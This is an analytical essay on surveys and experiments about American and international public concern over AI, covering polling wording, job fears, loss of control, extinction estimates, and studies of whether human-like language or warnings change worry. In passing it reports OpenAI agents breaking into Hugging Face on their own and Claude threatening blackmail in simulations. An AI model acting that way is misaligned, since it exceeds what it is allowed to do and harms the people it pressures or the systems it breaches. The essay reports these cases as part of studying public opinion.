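Almost all the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, when millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Attitudes in Ipsos's yearly survey, which now covers 32 countries, also shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023 and have changed little since (Ipsos, 2026).

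The jump in 2023 fits the uncertainty account fairly well, since a program that can hold a conversation makes people wonder what it is. It also fits a simpler explanation, that office workers had just seen a program do part of their job. The uncertainty account fits the years since then less well, because experts argued publicly about superintelligence throughout, but the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited never moved by more than two points.

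Pew's 2021 question explained AI as computer programs designed to learn tasks that people typically do. Pew dropped the explanation in 2022, and the share who were more concerned than excited went from 37 to 38 per cent. A year had passed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the explanation doesn't seem to have made much difference to how people felt about AI.

The events of 2026 provide another test of the uncertainty account. The share of adults who said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September, reported 53 per cent (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The rise came before the break-in and did not continue after it. This is some evidence against the uncertainty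 account, though people may not have heard about the break-in, or may not have thought it affected their daily lives.

Polls on the speed of AI development also show no increase in concern. At the end of May, 65 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64 per cent, from a poll the news agency ran with NORC at the University of Chicago. The two pollsters asked slightly different questions, so the comparison could hide a small change, but a large one would probably have shown up.

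### How much the answer options matter

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys to see how much the results depend on the wording. He included only surveys that contacted people at random, because polls of people who sign up to answer questions can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3 per cent agreed.

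All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the majority depended on the answers offered. Pew offers "equally concerned and excited", which more than a third of people choose. The poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, which interviewed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, had almost no one in the middle. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good. Pew's figure for enthusiasm in June was 9 per cent, but the difference is more likely to come from many people with mixed feelings having to pick a side than from a rise in enthusiasm.

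People often have mixed feelings about AI. Across the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed, 52 per cent of people under 35 said AI made them nervous and 56 per cent said they were excited about it, so at least 8 per cent must have said both. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 American citizens choose as many descriptions of their feelings as they liked, 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent chose "concerned".

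### Jobs, hacking and data centres

Many of the most common worries don't require any view about what intelligence is. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53 per cent were worried that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work, while 37 per cent said they weren't worried about it at all.

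Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota whom AP interviewed for its October story, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagined a stream of self-driving trucks going up and down the motorway day and night. A truck only has to drive well to put him out of work, whether or not it understands anything or could do any other job.

If engineers solved the problem of controlling AI, people who are worried about their jobs might have more reason to worry. Companies are more likely to replace employees with a machine if it reliably does what they tell it to.

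The ABC News poll asked people how great a risk they saw of several possible results of the growth of AI:

| Possible result | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking is the most common worry on the list and the one that testers can check most directly. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-6 Astra attack a browser. We can't tell from the answers whether people had in mind criminals who use AI or agents that break in on their own, as happened at Hugging Face. Neither worry requires deciding whether the attacker is intelligent.

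About two-thirds of people in the same poll opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. Neighbours can object to a data centre's demand for electricity or land without caring what its computers do. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 voters in April, in which 63 per cent said AI mostly hurts privacy and 13 per cent said it helps.

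In Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that the researchers had never asked specifically about AI before, so its first appearance in the top ten doesn't show that the fear is growing.

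The exact ranks don't mean much either. Of the 1,221 adults in the Chapman survey, 51.9 per cent were afraid of AI harming politics and 51.8 per cent were afraid of someone they love becoming seriously ill, but the margin of error is almost 3 points. The survey does show that about half of Americans fear the harm AI could do to politics and the economy, and people could cause that harm with fairly ordinary AI.

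### Whether AI stays under control, and whose

Concern about control is just as widespread. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said so about economic growth and limiting environmental harm.

People rated each of these priorities separately, so they could call all of them important. Someone can also say that the government should keep AI under control without expecting it to fail. Most people would presumably say that the government should keep drinking water clean, including those who don't worry about the water they drink.

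In September, Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, and 52 per cent said people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent said autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order of concern in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

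This matters for the uncertainty account because people who worry about misuse are worried about what other people will tell AI to do. That worry would remain even if everyone knew that AI was a tool without goals of its own. But a third of Americans worry more about the machines themselves, which is too many to dismiss.

Many people also distrust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In May, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to encourage people to use AI for. Replacing workers and giving the companies more power each drew 78 per cent, but 71 per cent also said scientific and medical advances, so people aren't simply cynical. These answers are about control if control includes the institutions around a machine, but a better way of shutting down a model wouldn't change them. Requiring companies to meet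 independent safety standards might change them, and 86 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll supported that even if it slowed development.

Another worry was that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. Overall, 62 per cent saw a high risk of this, as did 67 per cent of adults under 50. It could happen without anyone losing control of a machine, if people kept asking AI what to do and following its advice until they could no longer manage without it.

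Support for stopping AI depends heavily on how pollsters describe the stop. Quinnipiac offered four policies for American AI companies, and 30 per cent of respondents wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News found that very few people think AI should be stopped completely. These results are compatible, because people can want development paused for a safety check without wanting it to end permanently.

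### Extinction

Polls about human extinction come closest to the argument for catastrophe, and their results vary the most:

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 61% said it could |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it is likely |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
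| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% said the risk is high |

The highest figures come from the most cautious wording. A person only has to think the chance isn't negligible to be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Roser reads the Quinnipiac result as showing that 73 per cent of Americans believe there is such a risk, which is reasonable if it isn't taken to mean that they expect extinction. The Reuters/Ipsos result, from Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), isn't directly comparable with the others because it concerns civilisation, which could collapse without everyone dying.

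People can also think extinction likely and still care more about other issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. Although 27 per cent thought extinction likely, only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

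About 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. About 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that highly, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but people who ranked AI in their top two seem to have done so mostly for reasons other than extinction.

Voters who didn't choose AI may still care about it. They could pick only two issues, and someone who can't see what a politician would do about extinction might sensibly choose the price of food. Theusch, the truck driver, mentioned the film *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control what happens. The two-issue limit also affects the result. AI seemed to matter to far more voters in NBC's November exit poll, which asked about AI and data centres directly.

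None of these questions specifies how AI would cause extinction. A respondent might be thinking of a superintelligence with the wrong goals, or of terrorists who use a chatbot to design a virus. Only the first risk depends on what kind of intelligence companies build.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, did distinguish between "expert-level" and "superhuman" systems. Half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. A person who expects good safeguards can agree with that statement without being worried, much as almost anyone would agree that aeroplanes would be dangerous without maintenance.

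### What people think AI is

According to the uncertainty account, people are also troubled by not knowing what AI is. The best evidence on this comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, including Chalmers, who restated the argument for superintelligence without the word intelligence. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, from which one sees or hears things and feels pleasure or pain.

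Half of the respondents estimated the chance that AI has such experience by giving a probability for particular dates. These are the median answers:

| Date | US adults | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 70% |

Ordinary Americans and AI researchers gave surprisingly similar answers. Both groups leaned only slightly towards thinking that people would be able to tell if an AI had subjective experience, with a median of 60 per cent. So the public and the researchers are about equally uncertain about what AI will become.

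This uncertainty does affect how dangerous people think AI would be. Among the public, 59 per cent agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14 per cent disagreed. Among the researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. This is the clearest support for the idea that people's worries depend on what kind of thing AI is.

The link people make between feelings and danger probably doesn't explain their worries about the AI they already use, since the typical American thought there was only a 5 per cent chance that it could feel anything. The link is also a weak guide to the real danger, because Omohundro's chess computer doesn't need feelings to seize resources in order to win more games. Neither group had a consensus on whether AI with subjective experience would treat people more morally, so people may connect feelings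 with danger simply because they expect something that feels to have wishes of its own.

A majority of the public also thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. Someone who believes that only a feeling being could be a good therapist, and then finds that a chatbot is good at it, has to give up the belief or conclude that the chatbot feels. So as AI improves, more people might come to think it has a mind, which by their own reasoning would make it more dangerous.

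The survey took place more than two years before the events of 2026, so the probabilities may have changed. Each respondent to the questions about danger saw a random half of the statements, so roughly 400 members of the public rated each one.

### Whether knowing more makes people calmer

People who use AI often tend to worry less about it. In the Chapman survey, 46 per cent of weekly users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55 per cent of people who never use it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, divided people by use more finely in February and March:

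| | Negative view of AI | Positive view of AI | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 46% | 11% | 23% |
| Light users | 47% | 15% | 8% |
| Heavy users | 34% | 23% | 5% |

If unfamiliarity with AI caused the unease, non-users would be the most negative. They are much less sure what to think than light users, but no more likely to have a negative view. Only heavy users are noticeably less negative, and they may use AI heavily because they already liked it.

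People can use AI without understanding it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), a survey of 5,154 adults, researcher Katherine Ognyanova says that use seems to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. People who know more about AI sometimes worry more. When the Future of Life Institute scored people on their knowledge of AI, high scorers were even more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop advanced systems. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that about three-quarters of people knew that AI can be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and learning this is unlikely to reassure anyone.

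Experts ought to be the calmest of all, and in Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), *Misalignments in AI Perception*, they were, up to a point. The researchers described 71 things AI might do within ten years, from creating many jobs to regarding humans as a threat. About 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI experts each rated 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether the development would be good or bad overall. On a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is the midpoint, the averages were:

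| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall verdict | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts thought most of these developments more likely than the public did, but thought it much less likely that AI would destroy humanity or that people would lose control of it. So the public and the experts differed most on some of the questions that the uncertainty account is about. The experts still rated the average scenario as somewhat risky, and their overall verdict was close to neutral.

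Brauner and colleagues then asked how people combine risk and benefit into an overall verdict. Their regressions, converted to the same scale, give

$$V_{\text{public}} = -3.6 - 0.36R + 0.70B$$

$$V_{\text{experts}} = -10.1 - 0.20R + 0.62B$$

R is a person's average risk rating, B is their average benefit rating, and V is the verdict the formula predicts. If someone's risk rating rises by 10 points and nothing else changes, the predicted verdict falls by 3.6 points for a member of the public and 2 points for an expert. Brauner and colleagues emphasise this difference in how the two groups weigh risk.

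The public is more negative than the experts, apparently because it expects more harm and less benefit from AI, not because of the difference in weights. Putting the public's average ratings (34.7 for risk and −5.2 for benefit) into the experts' formula gives a verdict of about −20, almost exactly what the public gave.

The experts aren't necessarily right. Many of them came from the researchers' own professional contacts, most were men, and their median age was about 36, compared with 51 for the public. Different experts could have given very different answers. The safety researchers in Field's survey, for example, doubted that people could always turn AI off. Experts may also like AI because they have chosen to work on it.

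### Whether the worries have one cause

CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. This suggests that unease about AI comes from more than doubts about control, since people can resent losing their jobs even to an AI that is under control.

The connection could have several causes. Fear of losing work might make people suspicious of everything else about AI. People who think AI is becoming very capable might expect it both to take jobs and to escape control, in which case the uncertainty account could still be partly right. Or people might have a general feeling about AI that influences all their answers.

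Brauner and colleagues provide some evidence that a general feeling about AI influences how people judge its risks and benefits. Among the German public, people who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with only −0.30 among the experts. Powerful technologies are often both useful and dangerous, so a strong tendency to see AI as one or the other may come from liking or disliking it. Earlier research found the same pattern with other technologies. A general feeling would make worries correlate in a poll even if none of them caused the others.

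Expected job losses can't be the only cause of public concern either. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by one. But the two rose together among adults under 30. In that group, 73 per cent now expect fewer jobs, up from 61 per cent two years earlier, and a majority are more concerned than excited for the first time.

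Politics affects some worries about AI but has little bearing on others. Majorities in both parties see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. But 66 per cent of Democrats see a high risk of greater inequality, compared with 36 per cent of Republicans, and for extinction the figures are 40 and 24 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September, reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Supporters of both parties face the same unanswered questions about what AI is, so those questions can't explain why they differ. Trust in the government might explain it, as might President Trump's description of warnings about AI as a "hoax".

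Some polls show no such division. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers found that 84 per cent of Republicans and 85 per cent of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society, though these totals could hide a difference in how strongly people felt. CBS News also reported that views don't closely follow age or party.

Brauner and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which people in richer countries mostly expressed worry and people in developing countries expressed excitement. People in Nigeria and Brazil had no better information than Americans about what kind of intelligence companies would build, but they may have expected to gain more from AI.

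Uncertainty about what AI is and whether people can control it is probably one source of public concern, but a lot of concern would remain without it. The evidence is better for control than for the nature of AI, since large majorities want the government to keep AI under human control, and relatively few people think today's systems have minds. These polls can't show how much of the concern comes from doubts about control, because they only show which opinions people tend to hold together. To find out, researchers would have to change what people believe about AI and see whether their concern changes too.

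## Whether the way AI is described changes public concern

Polls can't show whether calling a program intelligent makes people worry about it, because anxious people may be quicker to see a program as intelligent. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to two groups that read the same text, except for how it describes the program. If the groups are large, they will be about equally old, educated and fond of technology, so if one ends up more worried, the wording is probably the reason.

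Researchers have used this method to test two explanations of public concern. One is that the word "intelligence" and talk of machines that think and decide make AI sound more alarming than it is. The other is that people worry because of what they have heard AI might do. A duller name for the technology should reduce concern if the first explanation is right, but make little difference if the second is.

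### Different names for the same machine

In an early experiment, *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud–Redon (2020) collected words related to AI in a preliminary study of 705 people, then tested how the words affected anxiety about AI among 552 people. They found that wording mattered and that people viewed computers more positively than robots or "new technologies". Their published abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. Robots and computers are also different machines, so people may have been reacting to the machines they pictured rather than to the words.

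Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, compared "artificial intelligence" with nine other terms that researchers use for systems that make or support decisions. Each of 397 people, most of them British, saw one term and rated it on several scales from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for seven of the terms:

| Term | Controllable | Human-like | Capable | Complex |
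|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Algorithm | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.66 |
| Computer program | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Robot | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 | 3.82 |
| Machine learning | 3.38 | 2.09 | 3.69 | 3.79 |
| Decision support system | 3.37 | 2.33 | 3.45 | 3.24 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.43 | 1.93 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People thought "artificial intelligence" was harder to control than a computer program or a robot. But the difference between "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" was small enough to be due to chance, and people rated "decision support system" slightly less controllable than either. So the word "intelligence" doesn't seem to be what makes a system sound hard to control. People were much less familiar with decision support systems and statistical models than with computer programs, which might explain part of the pattern.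 It can't explain all of it, because people were also unfamiliar with robots and still considered them controllable.

Participants rated "artificial intelligence" the most human-like of the ten terms. But its average score for having intentions, free will, emotions and similar traits was 2.39, below the midpoint of 3, so the typical participant leaned towards saying that AI had none of these.

Langer and colleagues also asked participants how well the system would do compared with a person on 13 tasks, including predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The choice of term made no significant difference to their answers. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing a system with a person may have led participants to think of any system simply as "not a human".

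In a second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. Some read that a system analysed his calls at a customer service centre and evaluated his performance. Others read that it assigned him a machine part to check in a factory. Langer and colleagues changed only what they called the system, and in some versions a human manager made the decision instead. Participants rated how fair the decision was and how far they trusted it, from 1 to 7:

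| Who decides | Fairness, evaluating Chris | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, evaluating Chris | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 5.96 | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 5.62 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 5.91 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 5.73 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 5.56 | 3.67 | 4.60 |

"Artificial intelligence" got the lowest ratings for evaluating Chris. Calling the same system a "sophisticated statistical model" raised its fairness rating by about a point, a large effect for a change of name. But "computer program" rated hardly any better than "artificial intelligence", so removing the word "intelligence" wasn't enough to raise ratings much. For assigning work, the statistical model got the lowest ratings. Scores on a seven-question measure of the procedure's justice didn't differ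 significantly between the terms for either task.

The task affected fairness ratings much more than the name did. When the "artificial intelligence" assigned work instead of judging Chris, its rating rose by 2.6 points. People seem to object mainly to a machine listening to someone's calls and grading him.

Langer and colleagues asked people about imaginary situations and noted that their behaviour might differ from their answers. In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour more directly. They asked 115 people whose advice they would prefer when predicting stock prices and judging romantic attraction. Then they randomly assigned 568 people to advice with different labels and measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move their estimate towards the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears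 120 and changes the guess to 110 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5.

People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more closely, for both kinds of task. This shows that names matter, but not that the word "intelligence" frightens people, since neither name includes it. Someone might also ignore a chatbot's stock tips because it sounds frivolous rather than dangerous. Neither Langer and colleagues nor Chacon and colleagues measured fear of the technology, which is different from a lack of trust in its advice.

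### Human-like and neutral descriptions

The most thorough test of whether language affects concern used whole articles instead of single names. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues recruited Americans without a background in computer science between January and May. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles totalling seven or eight pages. Hou and colleagues kept the 815 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

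Four of the five groups read explanations of either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of each set of explanations. The human-like version described the systems as doing things that people do, such as thinking and deciding, while the neutral version described them as mechanisms that people used. For example, one human-like article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", which the neutral version changed to "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were "smart engines" in the human-like version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the neutral one.

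The remaining group of 97 people read articles warning about AI: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google so he could speak about the dangers, and a report of simulations in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

These are the results for five of the 13 outcomes Hou and colleagues measured. The wording effects are calculated from the published averages. A positive number means the rating rose more, or fell less, among people who read the human-like version.

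| Judgement | Effect of human-like wording | Bayes factor | Change after reading warnings | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI (five-point scale) | +0.03 | 7.1 for no effect | −0.14 | 1.5 for no change |
| How responsible the AI itself is for harm (rank from 1, most, to 3, least) | −0.01 | 7.3 for no effect | −0.07 | 2.2 for no change |
| AI will match or replace people at work (0 to 1) | +0.01 | 9.2 for no effect | 0.00 | 7.0 for no change |
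| Safety testing works (five-point scale) | −0.03 | 8.0 for no effect | −0.32 | 37 for a change |
| AI is good for society (five-point scale) | +0.03 | 8.2 for no effect | −0.40 | 147,324 for a change |

An effect of 0.03 would result if three readers in a hundred moved one step along the scale and the rest did not move. The margin of error on the loss-of-control result, calculated from the published significance tests, is about 0.11 points either way. The human-like wording could therefore have made people slightly more worried about losing control, but probably by no more than about 0.15 points on a scale that spans four points.

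The Bayes factors show how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid H_0)}{p(\text{data} \mid H_1)}$$

H₀ is the hypothesis that the wording has no effect, and H₁ is the hypothesis that it has one. For loss of control the factor is 7.1, so the results were 7.1 times as likely if wording has no effect as if it has one. A reader who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 88 per cent confident that wording has no effect. A reader who was 80 per cent confident that it has an effect should now be about 64 per cent confident that it doesn't.

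Ordinary significance tests can't show that human-like wording makes no difference, since a result that isn't significant may only mean that the experiment was too small. Hou and colleagues treat Bayes factors below 3 as inconclusive, those from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and those above 10 as strong evidence. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes gave moderate evidence that the wording made no difference. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will teach children as well as people do, was inconclusive.

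A Bayes factor depends on how large researchers assume an effect would be if it existed. For the five-point scales, Hou and colleagues assumed an effect of up to roughly half a point in either direction. Halving that figure weakens the evidence against an effect, because a very small effect is hard to tell apart from none. For recommendation systems and loss of control, for example, the factor falls from 4.9 to 2.6, which is inconclusive. The results are therefore good evidence against a sizeable effect, but they can't do much to rule out a tiny one.

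The results are also less certain for language models alone, the technology most warnings are about. Human-like wording raised concern about losing control of them by 0.12 points, but the Bayes factor of 1.9 in favour of no effect is too low to show whether the wording had an effect.

The claim that the word "intelligence" inflates fear therefore has little support, though nobody has tested exactly that claim. Langer and colleagues tested the word but didn't measure fear. Hou and colleagues measured worries about control, but everyone in their experiment answered questions about "AI systems", so even readers of the neutral articles still saw the term. The best evidence for the claim is that people gave "artificial intelligence" a low rating for evaluating an employee, but they rated "computer program" almost as low. Talking about capabilities, as Krakovna advises, may still make a warning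 clearer, but these experiments give little reason to think it would make the warning less frightening. The experiments also didn't test "super intelligence", the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use, so its effect is unknown.

### Texts that warn of danger

Hou and colleagues included the warnings to check that reading a few articles could change people's minds, and it did. The average rating of whether AI is good for society fell by 0.40, equivalent to four in ten readers each moving one step towards the negative end of the scale. The warnings also made people less confident that testing can make AI safe.

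Views on work didn't change, but the questions were about whether AI would match or replace people such as doctors and teachers, not whether that would be bad. Someone could become far more worried about AI after reading the articles and still give the same answers.

The result for loss of control is harder to interpret because Hou and colleagues asked about it using different statements before and after the reading. According to the table, people who read about AI seeking power and resorting to blackmail became, if anything, slightly less worried about losing control of it. But one of the earlier statements said people might become too reliant on AI, while one of the later ones made the much stronger claim that people might no longer be able to turn it off. Agreement would probably have fallen whatever people read in between.

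Agreement fell in every group, by 0.14 points among people who read the warnings, by an average of about 0.35 among those who read about language models, and by about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues compared the warning readers' answers only with their own earlier answers. Worry about control fell about 0.2 points less among the warning readers than among the language-model readers, and almost 0.6 points less than among the recommendation-system readers. The 0.2 is the fairer figure because language models are closer in subject to the warnings, though some of that difference could be chance.

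This experiment comes as close as any of these to testing whether changing people's beliefs about AI changes their concern, which the polls couldn't test. Reading about machines that escape control made people think worse of AI, and probably also made them more doubtful that it can be controlled. But the articles also covered false information and other harms, so we can't tell whether the doubts about control caused people's overall opinion to change.

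Hou and colleagues left the warnings' language unchanged, so the warnings differed from the other articles in wording as well as content. Saying that an AI "threatened" someone, for example, is already human-like language. Researchers would need to write the same warning with and without such language to separate the effects of wording and content completely. But human-like wording had almost no effect in the other articles, so the content is more likely the cause.

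If warnings about catastrophe do raise concern, they might draw attention away from problems that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms to society or about its benefits.

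Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as job losses and discrimination, than about threats to humanity's existence. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about the immediate ones. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

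This is a better test than Hou and colleagues' warnings because it had more than ten times as many participants and compared people who saw different headlines, instead of comparing one group with itself. A commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, criticises Hoes for calling extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, but accepts the finding because any bias of hers would have favoured the opposite result. But a headline, unlike an argument, can remind people of a danger without giving them a reason to believe in it. The experiments also measured concern, so they don't show how journalists or governments divide their limited time between dangers.

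### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, an audience at Harvard University heard Nate Soares argue that AI threatens catastrophe. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

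They asked people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, assuming that nobody does much to hold the companies back. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose by one range, from a midpoint of 50 per cent to a midpoint of 70 per cent. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

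The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's estimates before the event, and afterwards the people who knew the subject best had lower estimates than the rest. This doesn't fit the explanation that the argument persuades people when they first hear it and that the others had already taken it into account. In that case, people who had heard a great deal about it should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps the first impression fades, or people come across good objections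 later. Newcomers who spend an evening at a talk about extinction may also be unusually worried already. The experts' average fell because of two people.

The audience was unusually concerned about AI even before Soares spoke. Its median estimate was then ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although that question didn't ask them to assume that companies would go largely unimpeded. In the audience, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 national poll.

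The survey also had no control group, such as a similar audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on something else. Kestin and Soares therefore can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of sitting in a sympathetic crowd and guessing what the organisers hoped to hear. They acknowledge the social pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove. One of them was also the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they weren't convinced, the reported average change is too high.

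The Harvard survey is weak evidence on its own that arguments raise concern, but it agrees with the randomised experiments. Together they make a fairly good case that telling people what AI might do makes them more worried, at least while they are answering the questionnaire. The effects are moderate. The warnings in Hou and colleagues' experiment shifted participants' overall view of AI by a tenth of the scale, and most of the Harvard audience did not change their estimate. Experts may be even harder to persuade, as Field found that a short passage barely changed their answers.

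None of this shows whether the concern is justified, because people who can't check a warning could react the same way whether it is true or false.

### What one session can't measure

All these studies measured people's views within a single session or survey. Hou and colleagues point out that the effects of wording could build up slowly, or could be too small to detect in a sample of 815 people but still matter when millions read the same news. Participants in their experiment spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, whereas an American who follows the news might read every day for years about machines that "think" and "decide".

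The effect of a familiar word is also hard to measure. The people who read the neutral articles in 2026 had been hearing about artificial intelligence all their lives, from films, advertisements and the companies that sell it. If the name has shaped how they see the technology, it had done so before the experiment, and a few pages of careful prose wouldn't undo it. The experiment can measure only the effect of adding a little more human-like language after decades of exposure.

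With warnings, by contrast, researchers can see an effect straight away, but none of these studies shows how much of it remains after a month. Kestin and Soares could have found out by sending their audience the same question again in April.

A slow effect of wording would take much longer to detect. Researchers could send one group a weekly news digest that describes AI in human-like terms and another group the same digest in neutral terms, then compare the groups' levels of concern after a year. Both groups would also hear about AI elsewhere, so the difference between them would probably be smaller than the actual effect of the wording.
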